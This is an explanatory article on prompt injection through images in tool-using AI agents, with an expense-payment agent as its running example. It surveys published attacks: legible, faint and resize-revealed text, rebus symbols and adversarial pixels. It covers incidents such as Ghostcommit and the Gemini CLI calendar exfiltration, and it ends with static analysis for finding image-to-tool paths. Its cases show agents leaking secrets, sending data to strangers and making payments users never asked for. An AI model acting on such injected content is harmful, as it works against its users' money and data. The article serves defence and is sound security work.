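# Prompt injection through images in AI agents that use tools

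## How the content of an image becomes a tool argument

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Many agents now accept images as well as text, such as screenshots of web pages, scanned forms and photographs of receipts. These agents use a vision-language model, which takes both as input and produces text. Some of that text is tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with stated arguments. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and returns the results.

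Anyone who can get an image in front of the agent can put material into the model's input. Visual prompt injection is content that an outsider places in an image to make the model act on the outsider's aims instead of the user's. It is one type of prompt injection, a term used since 2022. The best-known type hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent reads while working. Attacks through images exploit the same weakness and raise some additional difficulties.

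### An agent that pays invoices

For example, an employee at a small company might photograph a supplier's invoice and ask an expense agent to pay it and email a confirmation. The agent has two tools, `pay_invoice(payee, account, amount)` and `send_email(to, body)`. If all goes well, the model reads the supplier's name and a total of $1,240.00 from the photograph, requests a payment of that amount, and then requests a short email to the employee.

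The employee asked the agent to pay the invoice but gave no amount, so the agent has to take the amount from the invoice, which the supplier, an outsider, wrote. A rule that no value from an image may reach a tool would stop many attacks, but it would also stop the agent from doing its job. The company probably already has the account number in its supplier records, so the agent could take it from there instead. Much of the difficulty in securing an agent like this is treating the two arguments differently when both appear on the same invoice.

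### From photograph to payment

The harness receives the photograph as a file and places it in a message to the model. Anthropic's *Vision*, a developer guide to the company's Claude models, shows the usual layout, in which a single user message holds an image block and a text block with the request. Claude receives no image metadata, and OpenAI likewise tells developers that its models do not process file names or metadata. The harness may well have a record of the photograph's provenance, meaning where it came from and what has happened to it since, but the model receives that information only if the harness passes it on in some other form.

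The service may then resize the image. Claude models process images in patches of 28 by 28 pixels, each of which counts as one visual token, and each model limits both the number of tokens and the length of the longer side. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives an example similar to the invoice. An A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch measures 1075 × 1520 pixels. It needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 patches, which exceeds the limit of 1,568 for models on the standard tier, so the service shrinks the page to 924 × 1307, which has about a quarter fewer pixels, and then pads it with blank pixels to 924 × 1316. A model on the high-resolution tier, with a limit of 4,784, would receive the page at full size.

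OpenAI has different rules. It uses 32-pixel patches and lets the developer choose a level of detail. On GPT-6 Astra, the lowest level fits every image into 512 × 512 pixels, which would shrink the invoice to roughly 362 × 512 and probably make its small print unreadable. If the developer doesn't choose a level, GPT-6 Astra keeps the original dimensions of all but enormous images, while GPT-5.4 applies a tighter limit. Heavy JPEG compression during re-encoding can also make text hard to read. Anthropic offers an option that rejects an oversized image instead of shrinking it, but the service still converts formats, corrects orientation and adds padding. The option does not cover PDF files, whose pages the service turns into images at dimensions the developer does not control.

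The makers of commercial models publish little about what happens after that, so the details here come from open-weight models. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), by the Qwen team at Alibaba, describes three components. A vision encoder turns the picture into a grid of numerical features. A small network called the merger compresses each 2 × 2 block of features into one visual token, a vector of the same length as the vectors that represent words inside the language model. The language model then processes the visual tokens along with the text. In the preceding model, Qwen2.5-VL, the image vectors enter the context "like the embedding of any other token" (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026). Qwen3-VL also adds visual features directly to the first three layers of the language model. Its developers trained it to read text in images, using some 30 million real images and about as many synthetic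 ones. Legible writing on an invoice therefore reaches the language model with much the same meaning as typed words, although the system never converts it into a string of characters.

By now the model has the whole situation in one input: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tool definitions, the user's request, any earlier steps, and the image. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, write the agent's decision at step *t* as

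*T*ₜ = *A*(*I*_sys, *I*_u, *H*ₜ₋₁, *C*ₜ)

Here *A* is the agent, *I*_sys the system instruction, *I*_u the user's request, *H*ₜ₋₁ the history of earlier calls and results, and *C*ₜ the content from outside. The result *T*ₜ is either nothing or a pair (*f*, args), a function name and its arguments. For the invoice, *f* is `pay_invoice` and args contains a payee, an account and an amount. The photograph is part of *C*ₜ, and all of *T*ₜ depends on *C*ₜ, so the photograph can change the function, any of the arguments, or whether a call happens.

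The model emits a request, the application's code performs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. Anthropic's *How tool use works* calls this a contract between application and model. Each request carries an identifier, a tool name and an input object that conforms to the tool's schema, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. The schema fixes only the shape of the arguments. It can require that `amount` be a number and `account` be text, but a fraudster's account number also meets that requirement.

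Deterministic code can check *f* and args after the model requests a tool call and before the call runs and any money is transferred. Tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, such as web search and web fetching, usually don't allow this check, because the operation has finished by the time the application sees the call. The loop then repeats, and each new request resends the conversation so far, so the photograph from the first step is normally still in the input when the model writes the email.

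### Why the model has no dependable boundary

SQL injection looks like a similar problem. An attacker types a fragment of a database command into a web form, and the database executes it. Parameterised queries fixed this by ensuring that the database engine never interprets the attacker's input as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token from all the tokens before it, and that computation has no separate category for instructions. David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", which has authority to act but can be manipulated into acting by someone without authority.

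Developers use special tokens to label the system prompt, the user's message and the tool results, and train the model to rank one above another. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) explains that these labels work only indirectly, because a word has the same starting vector whether it belongs to a command or to a document, and the model must infer from context which it is.

Models can mistake the source of a text because of its style. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measures this with classifiers trained on models' internal activations to detect which role label surrounded a neutral passage. When text in the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b sounded like the model's own reasoning but carried the user label, the classifiers gave an 85% probability that it was reasoning and only 2% that it was user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent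 leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers found the least confusion to 70% where they found the most. These experiments used only text, so the figures do not carry over to images, but they are a reason to distrust any defence that only adds a notice to the prompt saying that what follows is untrusted. Ying and colleagues also observed that models could often identify an injected instruction when asked about it, yet acted on such instructions while using tools.

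Changing the model's architecture helps somewhat. Zverev and colleagues apply a fixed rotation to the vector of every data token, so that from the first layer onward the model represents a word in a document differently from the same word in a command. Models with this change scored 12 to 44 percentage points higher than conventional ones on their measure of how well a model separates instructions from data. On one set of injection attacks, the average attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the model did what the attacker specified) fell from 45.6% to 28.1%.

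### What is different about images

Instructions in images influence models less than typed instructions do. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language models on pairs of conflicting instructions, one typed and one drawn as an image of text. The models followed either instruction nearly every time when it appeared alone. When the two conflicted, the models were 2 to 300 times more likely to follow the typed one, depending on the model. The paper's proposed explanation is that training teaches models to obey text and to describe images.

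Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty for attackers in *Repeat-After-Me*. An injected instruction has to compete with the user's legitimate request. It must also make the model produce an exact function name and valid arguments, and one spelling mistake can make the call fail. Their attack still produced harmful tool calls in at least 47% of attempts on every commercial model they tested.

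The preference for text is a result of training, and defenders cannot treat it as a security boundary. Zhang and colleagues weakened it by fine-tuning on harmless instructions in image form, which a developer might do for innocent reasons. The preference also varies between models. When the researchers delivered stock injections as images of documents, Grok 4.3 made the attacker's tool call in 64.3% of cases on one benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.7 made it in none.

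Models obey instructions in text more readily than instructions in images, but a harness can remove this advantage by converting the image to text. Some systems run optical character recognition (OCR) on the image first. Others use model routing, in which several models share a task and one may describe the image for another that handles only text. Either way, the attacker's sentence then arrives as text. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) identifies a common assumption behind such designs, that OCR output is neutral and can be passed on without any record of its origin.

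In other respects, images are harder to defend against than text. A filter for suspicious phrases is weak even on text, because an attacker can keep rewording a sentence. With an image, the filter has no phrases to check until a program extracts the text, and a separate OCR program may not read it as the model does. An image also has no equivalent of an email's sender field or a web page's elements, which code can tell apart. The supplier's printed total, the employee's handwritten note in the margin and a sticker that somebody else put on the page all reach the model in one grid of patches, with nothing to show who wrote each.

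Telling the model to ignore writing in images would also make it ignore text it needs, such as the total on an invoice. Users sometimes put their own requests in images too, and *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) renders 7,192 user requests as images for training. Preprocessing can also change what the model receives. Shrinking a page can erase its small print or, in image-scaling attacks, reveal content that nobody could see at full size, so a person who inspects the original file may see a different image from the one the model received.

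### What the attacker controls

The attacker controls all or part of the image, but not the user's request, the system prompt, the tool definitions or the harness. Chen and colleagues make the same assumptions and add that the attacker cannot change the chat history. Their attacker cannot see inside the model but can send it trial images and watch the responses. This allows an adaptive attack, which the attacker revises according to how the system or defence behaves. It is also prudent to assume that the attacker knows the names and parameters of the tools, since Anthropic publishes the schemas of its shell, file-editing and browser tools.

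For the expense agent, the attacker might be the supplier, someone who altered the invoice in transit, or a stranger who emails a picture to the accounts mailbox. The threat model excludes dishonest employees, because they could type a bad request directly. It also excludes intruders who have taken over the harness, because careful handling of images wouldn't stop them.

A file supplied by a trusted person can still contain untrusted content. The employee took the photograph, but the supplier composed what is in it. Zhang and colleagues treat documents from users as untrusted for much the same reason. They also treat every tool result as untrusted, because a harness generally cannot identify which results an attacker has influenced.

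### Three results of an attack

The most obvious result is a call to a different tool. For example, the employee asks only for the invoice total, and the model calls `pay_invoice`. In another case, the employee asks for a payment, and the model uses `send_email` to send company records to a stranger. In the notation above, *f* has changed, and a check on whether the tool suits the task has a fair chance of detecting this.

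An attacker can do as much damage without changing the tool *f*. For example, when an employee wants a payment made, the model may call `pay_invoice` with the correct payee but the attacker's account. Someone who monitors only which tools run will see nothing unusual. Ying and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the right tool sends an email to a substituted recipient. They use a separate check for this, which compares the arguments with the people and targets that the user named or the task has already established.

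An image can cause a wrong tool call without containing an instruction, by giving the model false information. Suppose the photograph shows a forged approval stamp, or a notice that the supplier has moved to another bank. The model treats this as fact and makes a call that would be right if it were true. The trace, the time-ordered record of model calls, tool calls and results, then contains a request, a sensible-looking reason and a payment that matches both. Comparing the call with the employee's words helps little, because the employee named neither an account nor an amount. Whether the call should be allowed depends on what evidence may authorize each argument.

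Cases of this kind overlap with ordinary fraud. If a supplier bills for paper it never delivered, an agent that reads the invoice correctly and resists every injected instruction would still pay, and a human clerk could make the same mistake. The remedy for both is to match the invoice against an order and a delivery note.

### Source, sink and influence

Security engineers have long traced untrusted input through programs, and their vocabulary carries over. A source is a point where content that an outsider may control enters the agent. The photograph upload is one, and so is any mailbox or web page from which a tool fetches pictures. A sink is a tool call or argument through which that content can do harm, such as `account` in `pay_invoice` or `to` in `send_email`. A taint label is a mark on a piece of data, recording that the data came from an untrusted source or bears the influence of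 one. (Ying and colleagues use "Taint" for something else, a check on whether a call serves the user's goal.)

An explicit flow occurs when source content reappears in a tool argument, copied or reworded. When "$1,240.00" on the page becomes `1240.00` in the call, the flow is explicit and wanted, but a fraudulent account number can reach the call in the same way.

Implicit influence is harder to detect because the image changes the agent's decision without appearing in the argument. For example, the forged approval stamp might lead the agent to pay, using the payee and account from the company's records and the amount from the purchase order. None of these arguments comes from the image, but the agent would not have paid without it. Similarly, an untrusted value in a program's conditional statement can determine which branch runs without appearing in the output. Searching the arguments for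 text from the invoice would find nothing, but counterfactual replay might reveal the influence. This method runs the step again with the image removed or replaced to see whether the action changes.

Strictly tracking implicit influence soon becomes unworkable, though, because the model reads the photograph and the request together, so everything it writes afterwards would be labelled as tainted. David C relays a simple rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model that processes information from some party drops to that party's privileges. This is a good default, but it is too strict for the expense agent. A supplier has no right to make the company pay, so an agent with only the supplier's privileges could read the invoice but not act on it. Workable controls have to apply to individual arguments. The agent can take the amount from the image, subject to a limit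 or a check, but it has to take the account from a record that the supplier cannot write to.

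## How published attacks place instructions in images and other media

Since 2023, researchers have published various ways to give an agent instructions through an image. The attacks differ in what a person looking at the image would notice and in what the attacker must know beforehand. Both differences matter for securing an agent, because a human reviewer may stop one kind of attack but be unable to detect another.

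| What the attack exploits | What a person sees | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Readable text | The instruction, if anyone opens the image | Roughly what the agent's tools can do |
| Text too faint or small to notice | An ordinary picture | Also whether the text will survive processing |
| Text that appears after resizing | An ordinary picture at full size | How the system shrinks images |
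| Symbols that the model reads as a command | Icons or small drawings | That the model can solve picture puzzles |
| Pixel changes computed against a known model | A picture with some noise, or no visible change | The weights of the model or of a similar one |

In some experiments, the attack made the model give a biased or false answer. In others, it made the model send private data to a stranger, which is harder because the tool call has to be exact. An experiment that changed only the model's answers therefore does not show that the attack can make a model misuse its tools.

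### Readable text

An attacker can write the instruction as text in the image. In a harmless example from NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI*, a photograph shows a person in a T-shirt with a line of code on it, and the model responds by writing the program. A model that can read an invoice can also read an instruction written this way, so the attacker needs only a way to get the image to the agent and a fair guess at what its tools do. An adaptive attack, such as Chen and colleagues', also requires a way to test images on the system.

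Legible text can escape notice if nobody opens the file. In July 2026 the ASSET Research Group, an academic team, disclosed Ghostcommit, an attack on AI coding assistants that Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes. The attacker submits a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a software project) containing a PNG image and a file called AGENTS.md, where coding agents look for a project's conventions. AGENTS.md refers the agent to the image and presents it as trustworthy. A human reviewer reads the code and probably skips the image. After the project accepts the changes, a developer gives the agent an ordinary task. The agent follows the instructions in the image, reads files that contain secrets, and writes those secrets into the source code in a disguised form.

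The Ghostcommit researchers used an image because plain text had failed. According to Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images*, AI code reviewers such as Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit immediately flagged a pull request that openly asked for the secrets. The researchers then split the request between a harmless-looking text file and an image. The attack still relied heavily on the text file, because models give typed instructions more weight than instructions in images, and here a typed instruction presented the image as legitimate. Ghostcommit is therefore weaker evidence of what an image can do without supporting text.

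Claude Sonnet leaked the secrets when it ran in the coding tools Cursor and Antigravity. In Anthropic's Claude Code, it read the same convention but refused, stating that exfiltrating secrets was inappropriate. Every model the researchers tried in Claude Code refused. They concluded that the outcome depended more on the harness than on the model. The harness determines which project files the model receives, what standing instructions accompany them and which guardrails apply, but the comparison does not show which of these made the difference. For a buyer, a good test result for a model in one harness is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

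The harmful tool call in Ghostcommit wrote to a file, which coding agents do all day, and only the content it wrote was unusual.

### Text too faint or small to notice

An attacker can hide instructions from people by writing them in pale letters on a pale background, or in type a millimetre high. A vision-language model may still read them, because it receives numerical pixel values and a slight difference between the letters and their background can be enough. The attacker needs no more access than for legible text. The main practical limit is that the text must stay readable after any shrinking and compression applied before the image reaches the model.

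AI browsers are exposed to prompt injection through images because they take screenshots of pages that strangers wrote. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Willison reports that the Brave browser's security team found such injections worked in Perplexity's Comet and other AI browsers. The team called indirect prompt injection a systemic problem for AI browsers. It warned that a user signed in to a bank or email account could lose money or private data merely by asking the browser to summarise a Reddit post. The injections worked on released products, while the warning about losses concerns what the browser's access would allow. For developers, this means a screenshot can carry injected instructions even though the agent's own trusted software created the file.

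DeepKeep, an AI security company, disclosed a related weakness in July 2026 under the name InkJect. IT-Online reports that the attacker hides instructions in an image in a public repository. Vision-language models that encounter the image during regular work then perform unauthorized actions, with no indication to the user. DeepKeep's research found that major AI companies' guardrails against text injections do not extend to visual processing. InkJect is reasonable evidence of this gap, but "unauthorized actions" could range from a misleading summary to a malicious tool call, so it does not help much in estimating the risk to a particular tool or argument.

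### Text that appears after resizing

When software shrinks an image, it computes each pixel of the small version from several pixels of the large one. Bicubic interpolation, a common method, uses the 16 pixels around each target point and gives some more weight than others. An attacker who changes mainly the heavily weighted pixels can control what the small image looks like while leaving the large one almost unchanged. This works because of aliasing, in which coarse sampling turns one pattern into another. Researchers had earlier used this effect against computer-vision systems that accepted only one image size.

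*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, applied the method to agents. The main demonstration used Gemini CLI, a command-line agent from Google. The researchers connected it to Zapier, a service that lets software act in other applications such as calendars and email. They used Zapier's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of offering tools to a model, with its default configuration. That configuration sets `trust=True` in Gemini CLI's settings file, which makes the CLI run every MCP tool call without asking the user.

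In the demonstration, a user uploads an image that looks harmless. Software shrinks the image before the model receives it, which makes a hidden instruction legible. The CLI doesn't show the user the smaller version. The model follows the instruction and calls Zapier's tools, which take data from the user's Google Calendar and email it to the attacker. The user gets no request for confirmation.

The model failed by treating text in the picture as a request and choosing tools and a recipient that served only the attacker. The configuration failed by letting those calls run without anyone seeing them. With the trust setting off, the model would presumably have made the same request, but the user would have had a chance to question the email to a stranger. Changing the setting would not make the model better at judging whose instructions it is reading. A more resistant model would make successful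 attacks rarer, but with the trust setting on, any that succeeded would still run unseen.

A third problem was that preprocessing gave the model a different image from the one the user saw. The researchers found the same mismatch in Vertex AI Studio, Google's platform for developers, where the interface displays the full-size image but the model receives the smaller one. They also demonstrated scaling attacks on Gemini's web interface and API, on Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on an agent called Genspark. The post describes data theft in detail only for Gemini CLI and gives no success rates for any of the products.

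This attack does not require access to the model's weights, but the attacker must know how the system shrinks images, and libraries implement the same algorithm differently. The researchers inferred the method by sending test images and examining the distortions. They also released Anamorpher, an open-source tool that generates such images and so reduces the skill the attack requires. The attack does not work on systems that pass images on at their original size, and Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking them. If shrinking is unavoidable, it recommends showing users the image that the model will receive. It considers choosing a less vulnerable algorithm an unreliable fix. Its strongest recommendation is that text in an image should never be able to start a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit confirmation.

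### Symbols that a model reads as a command

An image can convey an instruction without containing letters. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, gave models rows of pictures that work as a rebus. A printer, a person waving and a globe suggested printing "hello world", and the model wrote a program to do it. Other sequences suggested operating-system commands to read a file and to delete one. NVIDIA's video of the deletion example shows the model executing the command.

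NVIDIA attributes this to early fusion, a design in which the model processes image patches and words in one sequence from the first layer. Its example is Meta's Llama 4. In such a model, the word STOP on a road sign has nearly the same internal representation as the typed word. NVIDIA also mentions a simpler explanation, which is that developers train recent models to reason about pictures and solve puzzles. The reasoning steps shown in the demonstrations included a line about deciphering image puzzles.

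The attacker needs no access to the model's internals, and a filter for suspicious words would find none. But the evidence consists of video demonstrations without success rates, and NVIDIA describes no competing task from a user. A model that receives little besides a puzzle is likely to solve it. An agent in the middle of paying an invoice already has a benign prompt to follow, so a row of icons in the margin might well have no effect. Symbols also seem badly suited to conveying an exact argument, such as an account number, so they seem more dangerous for an agent that can run short commands than for one that makes payments.

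### Pixel changes computed against a known model

Someone who has the weights of an image-processing neural network can calculate how each pixel affects the probability of a chosen output, then adjust many pixels slightly until the model produces that output. Security researchers call having the weights white-box access. The altered image contains no writing and may look like an ordinary photograph with a little noise. Researchers have studied this weakness since at least 2014.

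Fu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Misusing Tools in Large Language Models With Visual Adversarial Examples*, used the method to produce tool calls. They attacked LLaMA Adapter, an open-weight model, and chose five calls with increasingly difficult syntax. The easiest deleted the user's email. Two sent messages, and one booked a trip from San Diego to Seattle. The hardest required the model to copy the user's earlier messages into a web address, so that opening the address would send the conversation to the attacker.

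Earlier attacks of this type worked with only one specific question from the user. Fu and colleagues computed each image using many questions at once, some about the picture and some unrelated to it, and then tested it on new questions. They also preserved the model's normal reply. The harness in their threat model hides tool calls from the conversation, so the user would see only a sensible answer.

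The model produced calls in the correct syntax about 98% of the time. The altered images scored about 0.9 for similarity to the originals, where identical images score 1. A call can have correct syntax and still contain a wrong argument, so the 98% overstates how often an attacker would get exactly the intended result. The figures come from the best of three attempts at making each image, though a real attacker would also keep the best one. Attempts that differed only in their random starting point ranged from almost perfect to complete failure. Fu and colleagues did not test whether their images worked on other models.

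They also observed that the attack doesn't break any safety alignment rule. Agents normally use tools, and sending an email is usually unobjectionable except that this user did not want it sent. Training a model to refuse harmful content doesn't enable it to tell what the user did not want.

A year later, *Imprompter* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024) attempted the harder task of making the model pick out keywords from the user's conversation and send them to the attacker. Its attacks on two commercial products, Mistral's LeChat and ChatGLM, used garbled text. The researchers tested the image version only on a local copy of PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter model, where six images led to a syntactically correct tool call in 82% to 88% of cases. The similarity scores were lower than in 2023, at 0.58 to 0.79, so the noise was easier to see. The text attacks carried over to the products because the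 researchers could compute them on open-weight versions of the underlying models, which isn't possible for agents built on models whose weights are secret.

Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*, tried to attack agents without access to the victim model's weights. Their method, CrossInject, alters an image until several public vision encoders represent it much as they would represent a picture of the attacker's task. An unknown model may then represent it in the same way. CrossInject also changes the user's command and the external data that the agent retrieves, leaving only the system prompt intact. Its attack success rate was at least 26.4% higher than that of earlier methods. CrossInject is an important step in the history of these attacks, but it is weak evidence that an image alone can control a tool argument. An outsider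 who writes an invoice cannot also rewrite the employee's request, and Wang and colleagues explain that the actions of the digital agents they consider are mainly text responses.

*MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with much less control. The attacker is an advertiser or merchant who supplies one picture on an honest website and cannot change the page's code, its buttons or the agent's prompt. The attacker tries to control the agent's next browser action, for example by making it click a button inside the advertisement. The study used 163 recorded tasks from 137 websites and altered an area of about 300 by 300 pixels, roughly a tenth of a 720p screenshot.

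One of the two agents, SeeAct, first describes its next step in words and then turns the description into a browser action. Its final action matched the attacker's choice in 70.2% to 97.2% of cases, depending on the model, and the rate for the other agent, OpenClaw, was 98.5%. Written instructions placed in the same area succeeded in only 3.7% to 44.2% of cases. SeeAct's second step can offer some protection. With Llama 3.2, the picture controlled the description in 95.0% of cases but the final action in only 70.2%, probably because the second step also uses the page's HTML, which the attacker could not alter.

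Dai and colleagues explain the effect through attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much each part of its input contributes to the next output. In simplified form, patch *i* receives the weight

*w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

where *s*ᵢ is a score for how well the patch matches what the model is looking for. The weights add up to 1, so extra weight for the advertisement comes at the expense of the rest of the page. For example, ten patches with equal scores have a weight of 0.1 each. If the score of one patch rises by 3, its weight becomes 0.69, and each of the others drops to about 0.03. A small region can dominate the model's view of the page in this way.

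However, the attacker needs the model's weights and, in the researchers' timing tests, about an hour of computation per image. The calculation also uses the full screenshot and the agent's prompt, which a real advertiser would have to predict. All the models were fairly small and had open weights. The researchers also showed 30 participants pairs of screenshots, one from MIRAGE and one from another attack, and asked which looked malicious. Participants chose the MIRAGE image in 22 of 300 comparisons. MIRAGE was therefore less conspicuous than the other attacks, but this does not show that people would overlook it if they saw it alone.

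Keeping a model's weights secret does not fully protect it from this kind of attack. Machine Heart's *How a Near‑Invisible Image Can Make GPT‑5.4...* reports that a team at ETH Zurich under Florian Tramèr made nearly invisible changes to images that led GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok to give confident false answers. Promptfoo's *Invisible Visual Prompt Injection* describes an attack, tested on GPT-4o and GPT-5, that makes a model produce the exact text the attacker chose. This is closer to producing a tool call, which also has to be exact, but the attack affected only the model's text.

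Other attacks change answers more subtly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, use hidden patterns to steer the style, sentiment or point of view of a model's answers about an image. *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* presents images that have no apparent effect until the user gives a particular prompt, perhaps several turns later. The model then produces the attacker's message. This delay could matter for agents because the harness normally resends earlier images with every request. A tester who checks only the first response after an upload would miss the attack.

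A changed answer can also become a security problem when something else acts on it. For example, if a vision model describes an invoice falsely and a second model makes the payment, the second model bases that payment on the false description.

### Audio, video and scanned documents

A scanned document is an image, so any of these methods could apply to it. The *Render Before Reading* experiments with images of documents provide direct evidence of an effect on tool calls. In the Trend Micro publication *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III*, Park includes documents and images among the carriers of indirect prompt injection and raises the possibility that hidden instructions in Microsoft Office files could make an agent leak sensitive data. Unlike a scan, an Office file usually contains text that a program can inspect directly.

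The evidence on sound and video mainly concerns what models say. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites an empirical study of injection into audio-language models and an attack called VideoJail, which uses video for jailbreaking, or getting a model to produce content its developer forbids. Jailbreaks typically come from the user, so they are a different problem from a stranger's recording that changes a tool call. Wang and colleagues mention earlier white-box work in which altered images or sound made multimodal agents generate content of the attacker's choosing. These results leave open whether sound or video can control a tool argument. An agent that transcribes voice messages deserves the same suspicion as one that runs OCR on images, because both turn an outsider's words into text that the model reads.

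### Attacks in use

The image attacks described above are all demonstrations by researchers, on laboratory models or shipped products. One attack that someone has deployed against coding agents uses ordinary text. Abbi Labs' *Breakdown* (2026) summarises a report of 5 December 2026 by Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks. The team found 531 web domains serving the same file, which described a backup routine for coding agents. An agent that followed it would copy a project's entire committed history to an outside server. The file included safety advice, which made it look like responsible software. Of the 523 hosts with a recorded address, 521 were in two neighbouring address ranges at one hosting provider, which suggests a single operator. Unit 42 does not know whether any agent followed the instructions.

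Coding agents routinely copy code to remote servers, so the harm in this call comes from one argument, the server's address.

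## Finding image-to-tool paths in code and configuration

Static analysis inspects a program's code and settings without running it. For an agent that accepts images, the analyst lists the sources through which an outsider's image can reach the model and the sinks (tool calls that an attack could misuse), then looks for paths between them. A developer can do this by hand for a small agent, and automated tools can do it for thousands of agents. The analysis identifies places where an attack could do harm, but it can't predict whether a particular model would follow the instructions in a particular image.

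### Listing the sources and sinks

The upload handler is the easiest image source to find. A search for incoming files would miss screenshots because the agent's own software creates them. Email attachments enter through the code that fetches mail. Tools can also return images, for example when a file-reading tool opens a PNG. PDF pages are another source if the model's provider converts them to images.

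A practical method is to work backwards from the request to the model. The inspector finds each place where the harness adds an image to a message and traces the file's origin. If OCR or another model converts the image to text first, that text is still a possible source of injection, although it looks like any other string in the code.

To find sinks, the inspector starts with the list of registered tools and checks each tool's arguments. A tool's name is an unreliable guide to what it does. *How I Built a Static Analyzer for Prompt Injection* (Krishnegowda, 2026) describes agentic-guard, an open-source analyzer that classifies tools by name and description and so would miss a tool called `process()` that sends email.

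The danger of an operation depends partly on how the tool handles the agent's input before running it. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) compares three tools that run the same system command. The first passes the agent's input to the command, the second overwrites that input with a constant first, and the third checks it against a list of permitted values. A search for the command alone would report all three as equally dangerous.

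### Why the path breaks at the model call

Ordinary static taint analysis marks data from a source and follows it through assignments and function calls. If a web application puts the name of an uploaded file into a system command, the analyzer can trace the name from the upload to the command. For a function whose code it can't analyze, it relies on a summary of how the function's output depends on its input.

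In the expense agent, no line of code passes the photograph to `pay_invoice`. The harness sends the photograph to the model and then runs whichever function the reply names. The analyzer would need both a summary of the model's behaviour and the name of the function the harness will run, but the model chooses that function only at run time. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) write in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that there is "no fixed program to analyze".

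*Crossing the NL/PL Divide* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) explains why no single summary can cover every model call. The model may copy an input, paraphrase it, reduce it to a yes or no, or ignore it, and the same input can have different effects in different prompts. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) adds that the only effect of untrusted text may be on which tool the agent uses later. An analyzer therefore has to assume either that every input can affect the model's output, which produces false alarms, or that none can, which misses real paths.

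Xu and colleagues tested the assumption that every prompt input can reach every dangerous operation. They took 62 Python files that contained both a model call and a dangerous operation, and three reviewers judged 353 pairs of prompt inputs and operations. Reporting every pair as a path found all 110 real paths but also raised 243 false alarms, so recall (the share of real paths found) was 100% and precision (the share of reports that are correct) was 31.2%.

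The improved method first discarded inputs that had no visible effect on the model's reply in a trial run, then used another model to check whether the code passed the reply to the dangerous operation. Precision rose to 98.0% and recall fell to 87.3%. The trial run removed only 39 of the false alarms and the code check removed 202, so most of the false alarms came from ordinary code that never connected the reply to the operation. The code check can rule out less in an agent's harness, because the harness exists to connect the model's replies to tools.

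The trial run is also risky as a security check because it used plausible, ordinary inputs. A model that ignores a harmless logo in the corner of an invoice might not ignore an instruction there. The study's inputs were text, so it has no figures for images.

### Assuming that the model can reach every tool

agentic-guard assumes that the model can carry data from any source tool to any sink tool. If an agent can both read email and send it, agentic-guard reports a problem unless a person must approve the sending. It ranks the report by how much power the sink has and whether anyone can undo its effects. Toxic flow analysis, from Invariant Labs (2025), similarly builds a graph of the tool sequences an agent could run and looks for those that would cause a security violation. Neither tool has published precision or recall.

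The agentic-guard rule would not flag the expense agent. It looks for a source tool paired with a sink, but both of the agent's tools, `pay_invoice` and `send_email`, are sinks, and the photograph arrives in the user's message instead of through a tool. An inspector has to add the upload to the list of sources by hand.

*AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) starts from prompts instead of source tools. It builds a graph of an agent's prompts, tools, memory and approval rules, and assumes that the agent may call any tool the developer has given it. The researchers ran it on 5,399 Python projects and found possible paths from prompts to sensitive tools in 238 of them. They checked 100 reports by hand and judged 73 correct.

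Of the 27 false alarms, 25 contained a real path from the prompt to the tool, but the tool was less dangerous than reported. It might only read a file or run a restricted calculator. This is encouraging for the broad assumption, because better tool descriptions would remove many of these reports without hiding any paths.

The same team inspected 100 agents that had powerful tools but had triggered no report, and found nine risks that AgentFlow had missed. The main causes were custom wrappers around commands and tools that the program attached at runtime. This sample alone can't establish what share of all real risks AgentFlow missed, because that depends on how many agents triggered no report. But the misses show that an analyzer that assumes every tool is reachable can still miss paths if it fails to find some of the tools.

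The broad assumption can also flag too much. *CatchBench* (2026) compared scanners with a policy of flagging every capability that an agent's configuration declares, across 1,187 configurations. That policy has perfect recall by construction, but a scanner made of five simple rules had better precision and a recall of 0.910. The broad assumption adds little work for an agent with two tools, because a person can review every combination, but with 50 tools, reviewers would probably start ignoring the reports.

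### Following only the paths in the code

Other analyzers report only paths they can trace through written code. GitHub's CodeQL, a widely used analyzer, gained a check of this kind in July 2026. According to GitHub's announcement of CodeQL 2.26.0 (2026), the check looks for JavaScript and TypeScript code that makes the mistake of putting a user's input into the system prompt. The check follows the input only as far as the model. It also wouldn't report the expense agent, which puts its photograph in the user's message.

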